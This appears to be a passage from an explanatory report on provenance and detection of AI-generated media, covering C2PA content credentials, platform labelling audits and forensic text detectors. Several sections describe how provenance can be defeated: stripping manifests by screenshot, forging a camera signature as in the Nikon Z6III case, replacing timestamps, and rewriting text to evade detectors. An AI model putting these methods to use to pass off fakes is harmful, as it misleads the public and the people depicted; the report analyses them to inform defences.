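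A verifier would have to search the logs of many hosts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 60 providers offering over 500 models. If 60 providers each ran a log search with a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors were independent, a human-written text would match at least one log about 45% of the time. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each provider would need a rate of about one in 6,000. A gateway like OpenRouter could keep one log of all the requests that pass through it, but that log would miss requests that customers send directly to a provider.

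Hosts also have little commercial reason to keep searchable logs. Storage and searches cost money, and a customer who objects to being logged can move to a host that keeps no records or run the model privately. Their logs would therefore mainly cover people who don't care whether anyone can trace their output.

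## Whose cooperation do content credentials need?

Content credentials keep the record of a file's origin with the file, so a verifier doesn't have to ask the operator to search a log. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an alliance of more than 300 organisations and individuals that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Because the record travels with the file, anyone who handles the file can lose or break the record.

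### From the camera to the reader

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street, crops it on a laptop and sells it to a newspaper, which publishes it online. The camera, the editing program and the newspaper's website all support the C2PA standard. Its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, sets out what happens at each step.

The camera first writes assertions, which are statements about the picture. Every ordinary record needs at least two. One lists actions, such as "created". The other, called the hard binding, contains a cryptographic hash that ties the record to this exact file. The camera can add more, such as its model name and a thumbnail.

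Next, the camera lists the assertions in a claim, along with a hash of each one, and signs the claim with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which the camera embeds in the JPEG. Since the manifest sits inside the file, the camera has to leave the manifest's bytes out of the file's hash. A range of bytes left out this way is called an exclusion range.

The claim also separates the signer's own statements from information the signer only passes on. If the photographer types "Main Street, Tuesday" into a caption field, the camera should list the caption as "gathered", so that the camera maker doesn't vouch for it by signing.

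A signature is of little use to a verifier who doesn't know whose key made it. The camera maker therefore needs a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches that a key belongs to a particular signer. The reader's software follows the chain from that certificate up to an authority on C2PA's trust list, much as a browser does when it opens a secure website. The official list is fairly new and replaced a temporary one, which C2PA froze on January 1, 2026.

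Certificates expire, often long before people stop caring about a photograph. To keep the record valid, the camera gets a timestamp from a timestamping authority, which confirms that the signature existed at a certain time. A camera without an internet connection can't do this when it takes the photograph, so software has to add the timestamp later, before the certificate expires.

Cropping the picture changes its bytes, so the camera's hash no longer matches. The editing program therefore checks the original manifest, writes a new one that records the crop and the new hash, and signs it with its own certificate. It keeps the camera's manifest as an "ingredient", the standard's term for earlier material that went into a file. A clip in a longer video or the prompt given to an image generator can also be an ingredient.

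The newspaper's reader can still verify the camera's signature on the old manifest. But the published file no longer contains the uncropped picture, so nobody can recompute the camera's hash from it. The reader has to rely on the editing program's signed note that the original matched the camera's hash when the program opened it.

Finally, the reader's software finds the newest manifest, verifies the signatures, certificates, timestamps and assertion hashes, and recomputes the hash of the cropped picture. An AI-generated picture goes through the same steps, except that the operator's server adds the first signature, along with a statement that a model made the picture.

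### What a valid signature proves

If every check passes, the reader knows that the holder of a certain key signed these statements, and that nobody has since changed them or the protected parts of the file. The statements may still be false. *Content Credentials* excludes judgments about whether statements are true by design, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) concludes that a record can therefore be cryptographically valid and still mislead. For example, if a signer's software labels an AI picture "captured by a camera", the checks will still pass.

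Young and colleagues describe two ways someone could exploit this. To discredit a real photograph, an attacker could make a trivial change with an AI fill tool. The tool would truthfully sign that AI had modified the picture, and a website that showed only "modified with AI" could lead readers to dismiss it. Showing a thumbnail of the original and marking the edited region would let readers see how little had changed. To pass off an AI picture as real, the attacker could take a screenshot of it, add a false statement that a camera captured it, and sign with a stolen certificate. A more careful display wouldn't help in that case, because the theft has to become known and the reader's software has to stop trusting the certificate.

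A credential's value then depends on who signed it. Kherraz (2025), in *On-Device Watermarking*, points out that a person who distrusts the government won't be persuaded by its signature, that authoritarian governments can sign propaganda, and that a stranger's signature doesn't settle whether to trust a picture. Kherraz concludes that the standard by itself is only a minor improvement on checking whether the website hosting a picture is trustworthy. That seems too harsh, because if other sites leave a newspaper's signature in place, it can stay with a picture where the newspaper's web address no longer appears.

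### The chain of cooperators

| Party | What it has to do | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Camera maker or AI operator | sign the file at the start | the file looks like any unsigned file |
| Editing software | check the old record and sign a new one | the hash stops matching, or the record disappears |
| Distributor | keep the record, and sign for any resizing | the reader gets a bare picture or a broken record |
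| Certificate authority and keeper of the trust list | vouch for honest signers and revoke stolen keys | honest signers look unknown, or forgers look honest |
| Timestamping authority | date the signature | the record lapses when the certificate expires |
| Viewer's software | check the record and display the result | the reader sees nothing, or a wrong verdict |

Because a working record depends on six parties, it can often fail even when each is fairly reliable. If each of the six did its part for 90% of files, independently of the others, about 53% of files would reach the reader with a working record. At 70% each, about 12% would.

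Most of these failures leave no trace. C2PA acknowledges that its design doesn't protect against someone removing the manifest completely, and when a manifest is missing, the verifier can't tell why. Even a distributor that leaves the manifest alone will usually break the hash by saving the picture at a smaller size. Under the standard, the distributor can fix this by signing its own version, as the editing program did with the crop.

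Content credentials are easy to remove, which is a bigger problem for AI output than for camera photos. A newspaper that publishes a flood photo wants readers to know where it came from and will take some trouble to preserve the record. A hoaxer with a signed AI picture wants to hide its origin and can remove the record by taking a screenshot. Credentials on AI output therefore mostly identify pictures whose owners don't mind the label.

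### Recovering a lost record

C2PA handles lost metadata by having the signer store a second copy of the manifest in a repository. The signer links this copy to the picture in a way that survives the loss of metadata. The link can be an invisible watermark containing an identifier used to look up the manifest, or a perceptual fingerprint of the kind used in log lookup. C2PA (2025) recommends that people review fingerprint matches.

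A recovered manifest is weaker evidence than an embedded one. It contains the hash of the original file, which won't match a picture that a social network has recompressed. The specification requires software to reject the manifest as a match, because the mismatch could mean either that somebody altered the picture or that the search found the wrong manifest. A person can still compare the picture by eye with the thumbnail in the manifest, but that isn't cryptographic proof.

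Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. Only 20 justified high confidence, and all 20 depended on a manifest whose hash matched the file. They suggest showing the public only these results and leaving the others to forensic investigators. That would prevent some false accusations, but it would also keep ordinary readers from seeing the recovered record when a picture has been recompressed, which is common.

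Recovery also needs the cooperation of whoever runs the repository. C2PA doesn't operate a central one, and each operator sets its own rules on privacy and how long to keep manifests. The verifier's software also has to find the right repository, and in 2025 C2PA's members were still discussing how it should do that. If the AI company that signed the picture runs the repository, the company has to cooperate both when it makes the picture and when somebody checks it, as with log lookup.

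The verifier may also have to reveal what they are checking. For the lookup, their software either sends the whole file to the repository or reads the watermark on their own computer and sends only the identifier. The second method is better for privacy but requires a watermark reader that people can run themselves, which would help anyone trying to remove or forge the watermark.

Attackers can also target the link between a picture and its manifest. *Authenticated Contradictions* cites work in which an attacker crafts a picture whose fingerprint or watermark leads to someone else's manifest, so the picture inherits a legitimate history.

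### The Commission study's criticisms

Fritz sums up recent criticism of the standard in the study for the European Commission. The most basic complaint is that nobody verifies the signed statements, and C2PA accepts this as a description of the design. It responds that a verifier can judge how trustworthy the signer's equipment is. Under its conformance program, makers of cameras and software submit evidence that their products meet security requirements, and the certificate records the level they reached. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the firm Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency, found in their security analysis *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the program relies largely on what makers report about themselves, and that nobody examines a product's source code or tests how it works. The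 security levels are a sensible idea, but they don't answer the complaint when makers award them to themselves.

Critics also find the standard needlessly complicated. It layers several data formats, and Fritz reports that outsiders can't easily tell why, because the coalition developed the standard largely in private. C2PA replies that it chose established, well-tested formats so that existing systems could adopt the standard easily. It also says that every member can join the technical working group, but that isn't the same as public review. C2PA says it hasn't commissioned an independent review, although outsiders have published some. Golaszewski and colleagues agree that the underlying cryptography is well tested, but they found faults in how the standard combines its parts.

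Certificates cost money, and camera makers can afford them more easily than a freelance photographer or a small AI developer can. The C2PA paper that answers other criticisms doesn't discuss the price, but it defends the certificate system on the ground that websites and signed PDFs have relied on it for decades. Fritz also objects that Adobe's earlier list of permitted certificates was opaque and centred on one vendor. C2PA has largely met that objection with its official list, which any certificate authority can join by meeting the published requirements.

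Fritz's criticism that the standard lets software accept expired and revoked certificates needs qualification. Under version 2.3 of the specification, a signature with a trusted timestamp stays valid after its certificate expires, which is reasonable because the certificate was valid when the signer used it. Without a trusted timestamp, the signature expires with the certificate. Software must reject a certificate if it detects that the issuer has revoked it, but it may skip the online check that would reveal this, and a skipped check doesn't count as a failure. Software can therefore accept a revoked certificate and still comply with the standard.

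C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional, partly for privacy. The check sends the issuer a query about one certificate, which reveals something about what the verifier is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues would let software download the issuer's full list of revoked certificates instead, so the issuer wouldn't learn which one was being checked. C2PA forbids this because the lists can be long and slow to download. It prefers that the signer attach the issuer's answer when signing, but that answer won't reflect a key theft discovered a month later.

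There is a similar tradeoff between file size and privacy. Fritz estimates that a manifest often exceeds 10 kilobytes and is sometimes larger than the picture itself, which gives hosting services a reason to remove it. The specification recommends that software reserve 25 kilobytes for the signature alone when a format such as JPEG requires a fixed size in advance. C2PA lets signers store manifests outside the file, which solves the size problem, but the verifier must then contact a server that can see which files people are checking.

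Fritz describes an alternative called SEAL, which signs the metadata a file already has and publishes the signer's key through the internet's domain name system. It is smaller and doesn't require anyone to buy a certificate or contact a company's server. A SEAL signature establishes only that whoever controls a web domain signed the file. The signed metadata can still be false, and a website that strips all metadata would remove the signature too.

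### Security failures

Nikon's Z6III camera shows how a fault at the first link can spread along the chain. It was the first Nikon product with a C2PA-compatible signing service, which the company aimed mainly at news organisations and professional creators. In September 2025 Adam Horshack, a contributor to Nikon Rumors, showed that the camera would sign pictures it hadn't taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he generated an image of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it into Nikon's raw format, and grafted it onto a raw file from a second Z6III that couldn't sign. A flaw in the multiple-exposure mode then let him get the whole image signed as a genuine capture.

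Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped new users from installing certificates. It then promised to revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revocation works only if the viewer's software checks for it. heise online's *Photo news* reported that some checking sites still accepted the forged images. Golaszewski and colleagues later examined a forgery signed with a certificate that Nikon had revoked in November 2025. Adobe's checking tool showed the signature as valid, another tool showed it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. Both tools had passed C2PA's conformance program.

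Their analysis found other weaknesses that don't require a faulty camera:

- An attacker can replace a timestamp without breaking anything, because the signer signs first and the timestamp comes afterwards, so nothing in the signed data refers to it. An honest timestamping authority confirms only the present time, so a replacement should make an old picture look newer, which is a useful trick for someone passing off last year's flood as today's.
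- Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone put location data in an exclusion range, which lets a photographer remove it later for privacy. It also let the researchers substitute a false location, which one certified checking tool then displayed. The specification tells software to note when a file has extra exclusions, but that is only a notice.
- A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's secretary of state passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.

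C2PA adopted some of Golaszewski and colleagues' suggestions in version 2.3, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, from April 2026, didn't address any of the others. The researchers advise against relying on credentials yet in journalism, financial disclosures or court, while *The Generative AI Paradox* recommended starting with newsrooms and courts. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a newsroom that receives files directly from its own photographers can keep the originals, look up revoked certificates itself and insist on one checking tool. A member of the public with a copy from a social network can't do any of these things.

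### When the user runs the model

An AI company that signs pictures on its own servers controls the software, the signing key and the staff who manage both. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can do as they like with the software, which defeats credentials in two ways.

The simplest way to avoid content credentials is not to sign, just as a user can skip a sampling watermark. A picture without a manifest looks like most pictures online, and better cryptography would not change this, because a hoaxer gains nothing by signing.

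If the user does sign, the signature can't be trusted. Young and colleagues explain that the owner of an ordinary PC has administrator rights and can replace or modify any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Security chips can stop the owner from copying a key out of the machine, but they do little to stop an unauthorised program from using it there. A user could therefore use an image generator's key to sign a real photograph as AI-generated, or to attribute another model's picture to that generator. If many users shared one key, revoking it would also discredit the signatures of everyone who had signed honestly.

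Phones are better protected than PCs because Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has removed built-in restrictions and can confirm cryptographically that the expected signing program is running unmodified. A model that runs inside a phone maker's own app could therefore sign its output fairly reliably. Doing the same on a PC would mean rebuilding most applications so that sensitive parts run in isolated hardware, and the owner could still switch to a program that doesn't sign.

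Companies that host open-weight models could sign output on their own servers, but that would cover only the users who choose a host that signs.

Version 2.3 of the standard lets makers of local software obtain certificates that record a lower security level. This would help honest users, such as an illustrator who wants to declare that AI helped with a picture. But Young and colleagues worry that these signatures will weaken the reputation of the more secure ones, because each website can choose whether to show the difference.

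### Signing at capture

Camera credentials avoid the problem of open weights because they need nothing from AI developers or the people who run the models. Kherraz also argues that this route is more practical, since a few companies make most cameras and microphones, and governments can regulate those companies more easily than every AI model in the world.

Few devices sign their photographs yet. The cameras that Young and colleagues listed at the start of 2026, such as the Leica M11-P, Canon's EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II and Nikon's Z6III, are mostly expensive models for professionals, and the Pixel 10 is the only phone on the list. The image authentication company Truepic has worked with the chip maker Qualcomm on signing in phone hardware, which could bring it to cheaper devices. The law will also start to push device makers toward signing. But billions of people take pictures with phones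 that don't sign them, and the standard does nothing for real photographs from those phones.

How far a signature made at capture can be trusted depends on where in the device the signing happens. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that an app on an untrusted device can attest only that it received certain pixels and signed them. The app can't verify whether the pixels came from the camera's sensor or from a fake video feed that an attacker plugged in. The paper proposes encrypting the data on its way from the sensor and signing it in a protected part of the processor. Kherraz would go further by placing a signing chip directly after the component that turns the sensor's signal into numbers.

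Kherraz's precedent is Blu-ray, whose licensing body requires secure players and can revoke the keys of hacked ones. The comparison supports the claim that an industry can agree on secure hardware, but revocation works differently for cameras. A revoked player can't play new discs, while a revoked camera still takes pictures, and as the Nikon case showed, whether anyone finds out about the revocation depends on every checking tool.

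Secure hardware also can't help if somebody points the camera at a screen. A genuine camera can photograph an AI picture on a high-resolution display and sign a true statement that it took a photograph at that time. The signature is valid, but a reader will take it to mean that the scene was real. Signed details might reveal the trick, such as a location in an office building for a picture of a flood, which is one reason the Pixel's unprotected location data was a serious flaw. Otherwise the verifier has to rely on forensic detection, looking for visual traces of the screen such as reflections or a pattern of display pixels.

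Signing at capture can also expose the photographer. If every camera has its own key, someone could search the web for all pictures signed with the same key and work out who took them, which could endanger a journalist in an authoritarian country. Giving many cameras the same key would hide the photographer, but one hacked camera would then discredit the pictures from all of them. Kherraz prefers to give each camera a set of unique keys and have it pick one at random for each picture. This makes a photographer harder to trace without letting one hacked camera discredit the others, though somebody who collected enough pictures could still find some signed with the same key.

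As more pictures carry credentials, people may start to doubt genuine ones that don't. Young and colleagues raise this risk for people who record atrocities on whatever phone they have, and want signing to work on devices with little or no internet access. Checking tools could reduce the risk by displaying "no record found" instead of "unverified", with a note that most genuine photographs have no record either.

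## What can online platforms detect and label?

A platform receives each file as the user uploads it, with any credentials still attached. Everyone else sees the copy the platform makes afterwards, which is usually smaller and often has no credentials. A platform that wants to label AI content therefore starts with better evidence than a fact-checker looking at the same post.

That evidence can come from a watermark or metadata that the AI tool added to the file, the uploader's declaration that AI made it, or a classifier that the platform runs on the content.

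| Evidence | Who must cooperate besides the platform | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and credentials | the generator | the file never had a mark, or has lost it |
| Declaration | the uploader | the uploader lies, forgets or doesn't know the rule |
| Platform classifier | nobody | the classifier misses AI content or flags real content |

Only marks and credentials need the generator's cooperation. Sometimes the same company runs both the platform and the generator, as Google does with YouTube and Gemini, and Meta does with Instagram and its image generator. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools, even though these should be the easiest cases because one company controls every step.

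### What a platform knows

A platform has an account's history, whereas an outside verifier often has only a single post to judge. That history can change how likely a classifier's flag is to be correct. When 1% of posts are AI-made, the example detector's flags are right about 48% of the time. On an account where half of the posts are AI-made, they are right about 99% of the time.

An account's history can strongly suggest that its new posts are AI-made. *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, an investigation by the European non-profit AI Forensics, covered 354 TikTok accounts that had published more than 43,000 mostly AI-made posts, about 120 each. History is less useful against a hoaxer with a new account, and it can lead a platform to mislabel a real photograph from someone who usually posts AI art.

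Once a reviewer has identified a fake, a platform can also search its servers for copies of the file and label them all. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) describes similar advice from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In a case about a misleadingly edited clip of President Biden, the Board wanted Meta to attach the label to the video itself, so that it would appear no matter who posted the clip.

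A platform doesn't know what happened to a file before the upload. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that just saving an AI video to a laptop and uploading it to another platform removed the metadata that many services rely on. Cropping also removed it.

### Testing the platforms

Several groups have tested labelling by uploading content they knew was AI-made. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried content credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. None of the platforms kept the credentials, and only YouTube disclosed anything to viewers. Its notice, "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to open.

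One clip isn't enough to estimate a success rate. Indicator's first audit, the same month, covered 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, 55%, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of generators in *Drowning in AI Slop*. They asked ten tools for a realistic picture or video of a person walking down the street, posted the 17 resulting files from an empty account, and looked for labels 24 hours later. YouTube doesn't take single images, which left 59 uploads. The platforms labelled 36 of them (61%).

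| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| YouTube | about 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Instagram's jump is too large to be due to chance alone, though the two tests used different tools and the second was small. YouTube, by contrast, labelled everything tested from OpenAI in March but missed the one OpenAI video in September, even though the video's credentials were intact.

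Uploading a fresh file from a well-known company is an easy test. Rijsbosch and colleagues also looked at what people post. In late August they collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube through keyword searches, and three of the researchers checked 500 posts by eye for deepfakes, meaning generated or manipulated content that a viewer could take for real. Searches for words like "war", "police" and "Trump" turned up 43 deepfakes, 14 of which (33%) carried a platform label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

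The 33% covers only fakes that the coders could recognise, so a fake that fooled both the coders and the platform wouldn't be counted. The coders did miss some, since the platform had put AI labels on five posts in which they found no clear signs of AI.

Labels can also arrive too late. The Star (2025) mentions a TikTok video with a fake recording of President Trump berating the Cabinet, which had no AI label and drew more than 3 million views within days. If a platform labelled such a video after a week, the label would help hardly any of its viewers, but the platform would still do well in an audit that ignored timing.

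### Where the label gets lost

**Removal on upload.** A platform that strips metadata from an upload can still label the post, because its software can read the metadata first. But if somebody downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere, the next platform gets a file without credentials. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own uploads and found most of the original signals gone, apart from those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still read. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into downloaded files, both as metadata and as content credentials.

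Platforms can miss AI labels stored in formats they don't read. IPTC, the press standards body behind a common format for photo metadata, used Indicator's March results to work out which formats each platform read. Meta's generator wrote its AI label in the IPTC format, while Google and OpenAI put theirs inside C2PA credentials. Instagram appeared to read only the IPTC format and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest read both, but it couldn't interpret Google's credentials, which followed a different version of the C2PA standard from OpenAI's. By September Instagram was labelling several files that carried C2PA credentials, so it has probably begun reading them. Results also depended on the device used for the upload.

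These failures are the least excusable because the generator had added the metadata and the file still contained it. Reading two documented metadata formats is ordinary engineering work, and IPTC's director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms "simply need the will to prioritize it".

**Marks read but not shown.** Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Others show the label where few people look. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' dataset, 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description. According to Meta, Instagram users saw the "AI info" label more than a trillion times over 29 days in October 2024 and clicked on it or otherwise acted on it about 60 million times, or roughly six times per 100,000 views. This suggests that very few people would open a description to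 look for a label.

### Asking the uploader

Asking uploaders to declare AI content costs a platform almost nothing and works for any model. Most large platforms require a declaration. In August 2026, TikTok and YouTube required uploaders to disclose realistic AI content, Instagram required this for video and audio but not for still images, and X offered an optional label.

Compliance is poor. On the accounts that AI Forensics studied, 55% of the AI content had no label, only 10% of creators labelled consistently, and TikTok itself had labelled less than 1.38%. Advertisers may do worse, even though they are identifiable and have legal departments. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a scan by Resemble AI of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Resemble sells detection software and relied on its own detector, so the number of AI ads may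 be too high. But even if half of the flags were wrong, almost none of the remaining ads disclosed AI use.

Creators have a reason not to disclose AI use, since several studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that engagement can fall when a post carries an AI label. As recently as May 2026, Meta was relying on encouragement to get creators to disclose. Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels* describes a voluntary label for accounts that often post AI content, and notes that Instagram could have made it compulsory or reduced the reach of accounts that refused it.

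Meta changed its policy on December 2, and Instagram and Facebook now require a label on realistic AI images as well as video and audio, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. If Meta detects an undeclared AI post, it stops recommending the post. The creator can restore the post's reach by declaring that AI made it or by asking for a review. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, adds that creators who repeatedly fail to label AI content face restrictions on their whole profile or Page.

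The penalty deters creators only if Meta's classifier catches enough undeclared posts. Suppose a label cuts a post's views by 20%, and getting caught without one cuts them by 60%. Declaring then gets a creator more views on average only if Meta catches more than one in three undeclared posts. A creator whose AI videos regularly go undetected has no financial reason to declare them.

People whom Meta has wrongly flagged also have an incentive to lie. A photographer whose real picture loses reach can ask for a review and wait, or can falsely declare the picture to be AI-generated. If reviews are slow, some will choose the false declaration, and Meta will then have the photographer's own statement that a real photograph is AI-generated.

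### Real photographs labelled "Made with AI"

In May 2024, Meta began labeling posts "Made with AI" when it found industry-standard AI metadata or the uploader disclosed AI use. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on their real pictures. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) explains that many Photoshop tools could trigger it, even when AI had changed 1% or less of the picture.

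Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July. That September it announced another change, to make the label reflect how much AI had contributed. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024), the aim was to penalise photographers less for using an AI feature on a real photo. Meta's own account, Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, acknowledges that the company had been flagging content with minor AI edits.

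Photoshop had correctly recorded the use of an AI tool, and Meta, without using a classifier, turned that record into a claim that AI had made the picture. Better detection wouldn't have helped, because the mistake was in the label's wording. The mistake is an accidental version of the trivial-edit attack that Young and colleagues describe.

### Why platforms set their classifiers cautiously

Large platforms handle so many posts that even a small error rate affects many people. Suppose a platform receives 100 million posts a day and AI made 10 million of them. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly label 900,000 human posts every day. Raising the threshold until the rate was 0.01% would cut that to 9,000, but the classifier would also catch less AI content.

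Platforms also hear more complaints about real photographs labelled as AI than about unlabelled fakes. People notice a label on their own photograph at once and protest, often loudly, but people fooled by a fake usually don't know there is anything to complain about. Mantzarlis concludes that platforms appear to accept catching a fairly low share of AI content from other companies' tools while shifting the responsibility to users.

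In May 2026, YouTube began using a classifier to label videos that use AI. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, the system adds a label only if the creator hasn't said whether AI was used and the software detects "significant photorealistic AI use". Creators who disagree can change the label unless the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA metadata showing that AI generated all of it. The label alone doesn't affect recommendations or earnings.

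So creators can easily remove a false label on YouTube, but dishonest ones can remove a correct label in the same way. The system has probably still had an effect, since Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the share of YouTube videos with labels rose sharply among uploads from July onwards. People who post AI videos carelessly may leave the label in place.

X is testing a different remedy (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). Its automated labels would explain why the system flagged a post, so that the creator could respond to the specific reason, and X would use the responses to train the system. The explanations should help honest creators, but they also show hoaxers what to change to avoid being flagged.

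Meta's new policy needs more accurate detection than YouTube's because a flag from Meta reduces the creator's audience. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports Instagram's concession that its systems "may not always get this right". The obvious response would be to set a stricter threshold for reducing reach than for adding a label.

Platforms rarely publish the numbers outsiders need to judge these choices. LinkedIn said its classifiers correctly flagged generic AI content about 94% of the time in early testing, but PYMNTS notes that it gave no false-positive figure. The detection company Pangram estimates that AI wrote more than 40% of LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words. Suppose AI wrote 40% of posts and LinkedIn flagged 94% of those. Then 98% of its flags would be correct if it also flagged 1% of human posts, and 86% if it flagged 10%.

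Cautious labelling can also mislead viewers. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which people found unlabelled AI content more believable when other content carried labels. As a platform labels more content, viewers may therefore become more likely to believe the fakes it misses.

### When the model leaves no mark

If somebody makes a picture with a downloaded model that adds no mark, the platform has no mark to detect. Declarations depend on the uploader's honesty, and a person planning a hoax won't declare that the picture is AI-generated. The platform then has only its classifier, what it knows about the account, and any copies it has already identified.

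The published upload tests barely cover pictures from downloaded models, because the test files came from commercial services, most of which mark their output. The closest substitute is Luma, one of the ten tools in the September test. Its files had a visible logo but no machine-readable mark, and the platforms labelled two of seven uploads, compared with 34 of 52 for the other tools. The missing mark may not explain that gap, because files from Kling, another video and image tool, did carry AI metadata, and only one of those seven uploads got a label. A viewer or a classifier might also notice Luma's logo, which a picture from a downloaded model wouldn't have.

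The 33% labelling rate for deepfakes found through searches like "war" may be a better guide to what happens outside a test, since those posts presumably include content from models that don't mark their output and files whose marks were deliberately removed. Nobody knows how many such posts there are. Creators added some of the labels, so classifiers alone must have caught less than 33%.

If a platform relied only on marks, people who wanted to avoid a label would have more reason to use downloaded models. A classifier removes some of that advantage, but it may also label real photographs as AI-generated. That risk falls on people who post from ordinary phones, whose files have no credentials to show that the classifier is wrong.

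### Services that don't look

Some distributors, such as WhatsApp and Signal, can't inspect the messages they carry because end-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read them. Their servers can't read a picture's credentials, look for a watermark or run a classifier on it. Meta's published counts of AI labels cover Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but not WhatsApp.

The app on the recipient's phone could do some of this work after decrypting the message. Checking credentials would be fairly simple if the sender's app hadn't stripped them. Checking for a watermark would be harder, because companies are wary of putting a detector on every phone, and sending the picture to the AI company would defeat the purpose of encryption. A classifier could run on the phone too, but nobody at the messaging company would see its mistakes, and it would have no account history to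 use.

Other services could check for AI content but don't. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a review of 40 popular platforms in 2025 that found only 18 had rules on labelling it. Small forums and personal websites rarely have the staff or software to check uploads, and some platforms see no reason to try. People also move content between services, so a video that Instagram has correctly labelled can reach a family group chat without the label or the metadata it was based on.

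## How well can a verifier detect AI content without help?

Someone who receives a clip in a group chat without its label or metadata has only the file. Forensic detection uses that file alone, so it works only if AI content differs measurably from human content. The size of that difference depends on the model, the kind of content and what people have done to the file since it was made.

The classifier OpenAI released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written text in the company's own tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it six months later because of low accuracy. The best commercial text detectors now make very few mistakes on unedited AI text, though rewriting the text can still defeat them. Image detectors remain much weaker on the pictures people actually share.

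### Measuring how predictable a text is

Language models tend to choose probable words, so a verifier can run a text through a model and measure its perplexity, which is how improbable the words are under that model. Perplexity is a poor test on its own. A legal notice has low perplexity even when a lawyer wrote it, and an AI story about a capybara who studies astrophysics has high perplexity because the user asked for something unusual.

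DetectGPT, which Stanford researchers published in 2023, compares a text with altered copies of itself. A second model replaces short stretches of the text, many times over, and the scoring model computes the probability of each copy:

d = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

Here x is the original text, x̃ is an altered copy, and p is the probability that the scoring model assigns. A model's own text is near a local peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less probable. Suppose an AI passage has a log-probability of −200 and its altered copies average −220, so the difference d is 20. A human passage might start at −260, with copies averaging −263. The human passage is less probable overall, but d is only 3 because its author wasn't choosing words based on the model's probabilities.

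Binoculars uses two closely related models instead of altered copies. It measures how surprising the text is to one model and divides that by how surprising the other model's guesses at each word would be to the same model. The capybara story is surprising, but so are the second model's guesses, so the ratio stays low and Binoculars classifies the text as AI-made. *AEyeDE* (2026), which presents a newer text detector, gives the intuition that AI text is both predictable and unusually consistent across related models.

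Both methods' results vary widely between tests, although in principle they should cope with new models because neither trains on labelled examples. *MELD* (2026), which introduces a trained detector, retested Fast-DetectGPT, a faster descendant of DetectGPT. Its AUROC was 0.99 on an early collection of ChatGPT answers but 0.57 on MAGE, which covers ten subject areas and 27 models. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English, and used it only on English web pages.

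### Training a classifier

A trained classifier learns to tell human from AI text using labelled examples of both. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to train a separate classifier on each of four benchmark collections. Each classifier roughly matched or beat other researchers' more elaborate detectors on text from the collection it was trained on. They then tested each classifier on the other three collections. The table gives the share of AI text caught at 1% false positives.

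| Trained on | IntelLabs (peer reviews) | MAGE (mixed) | FAID (academic) | MIRAGE (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

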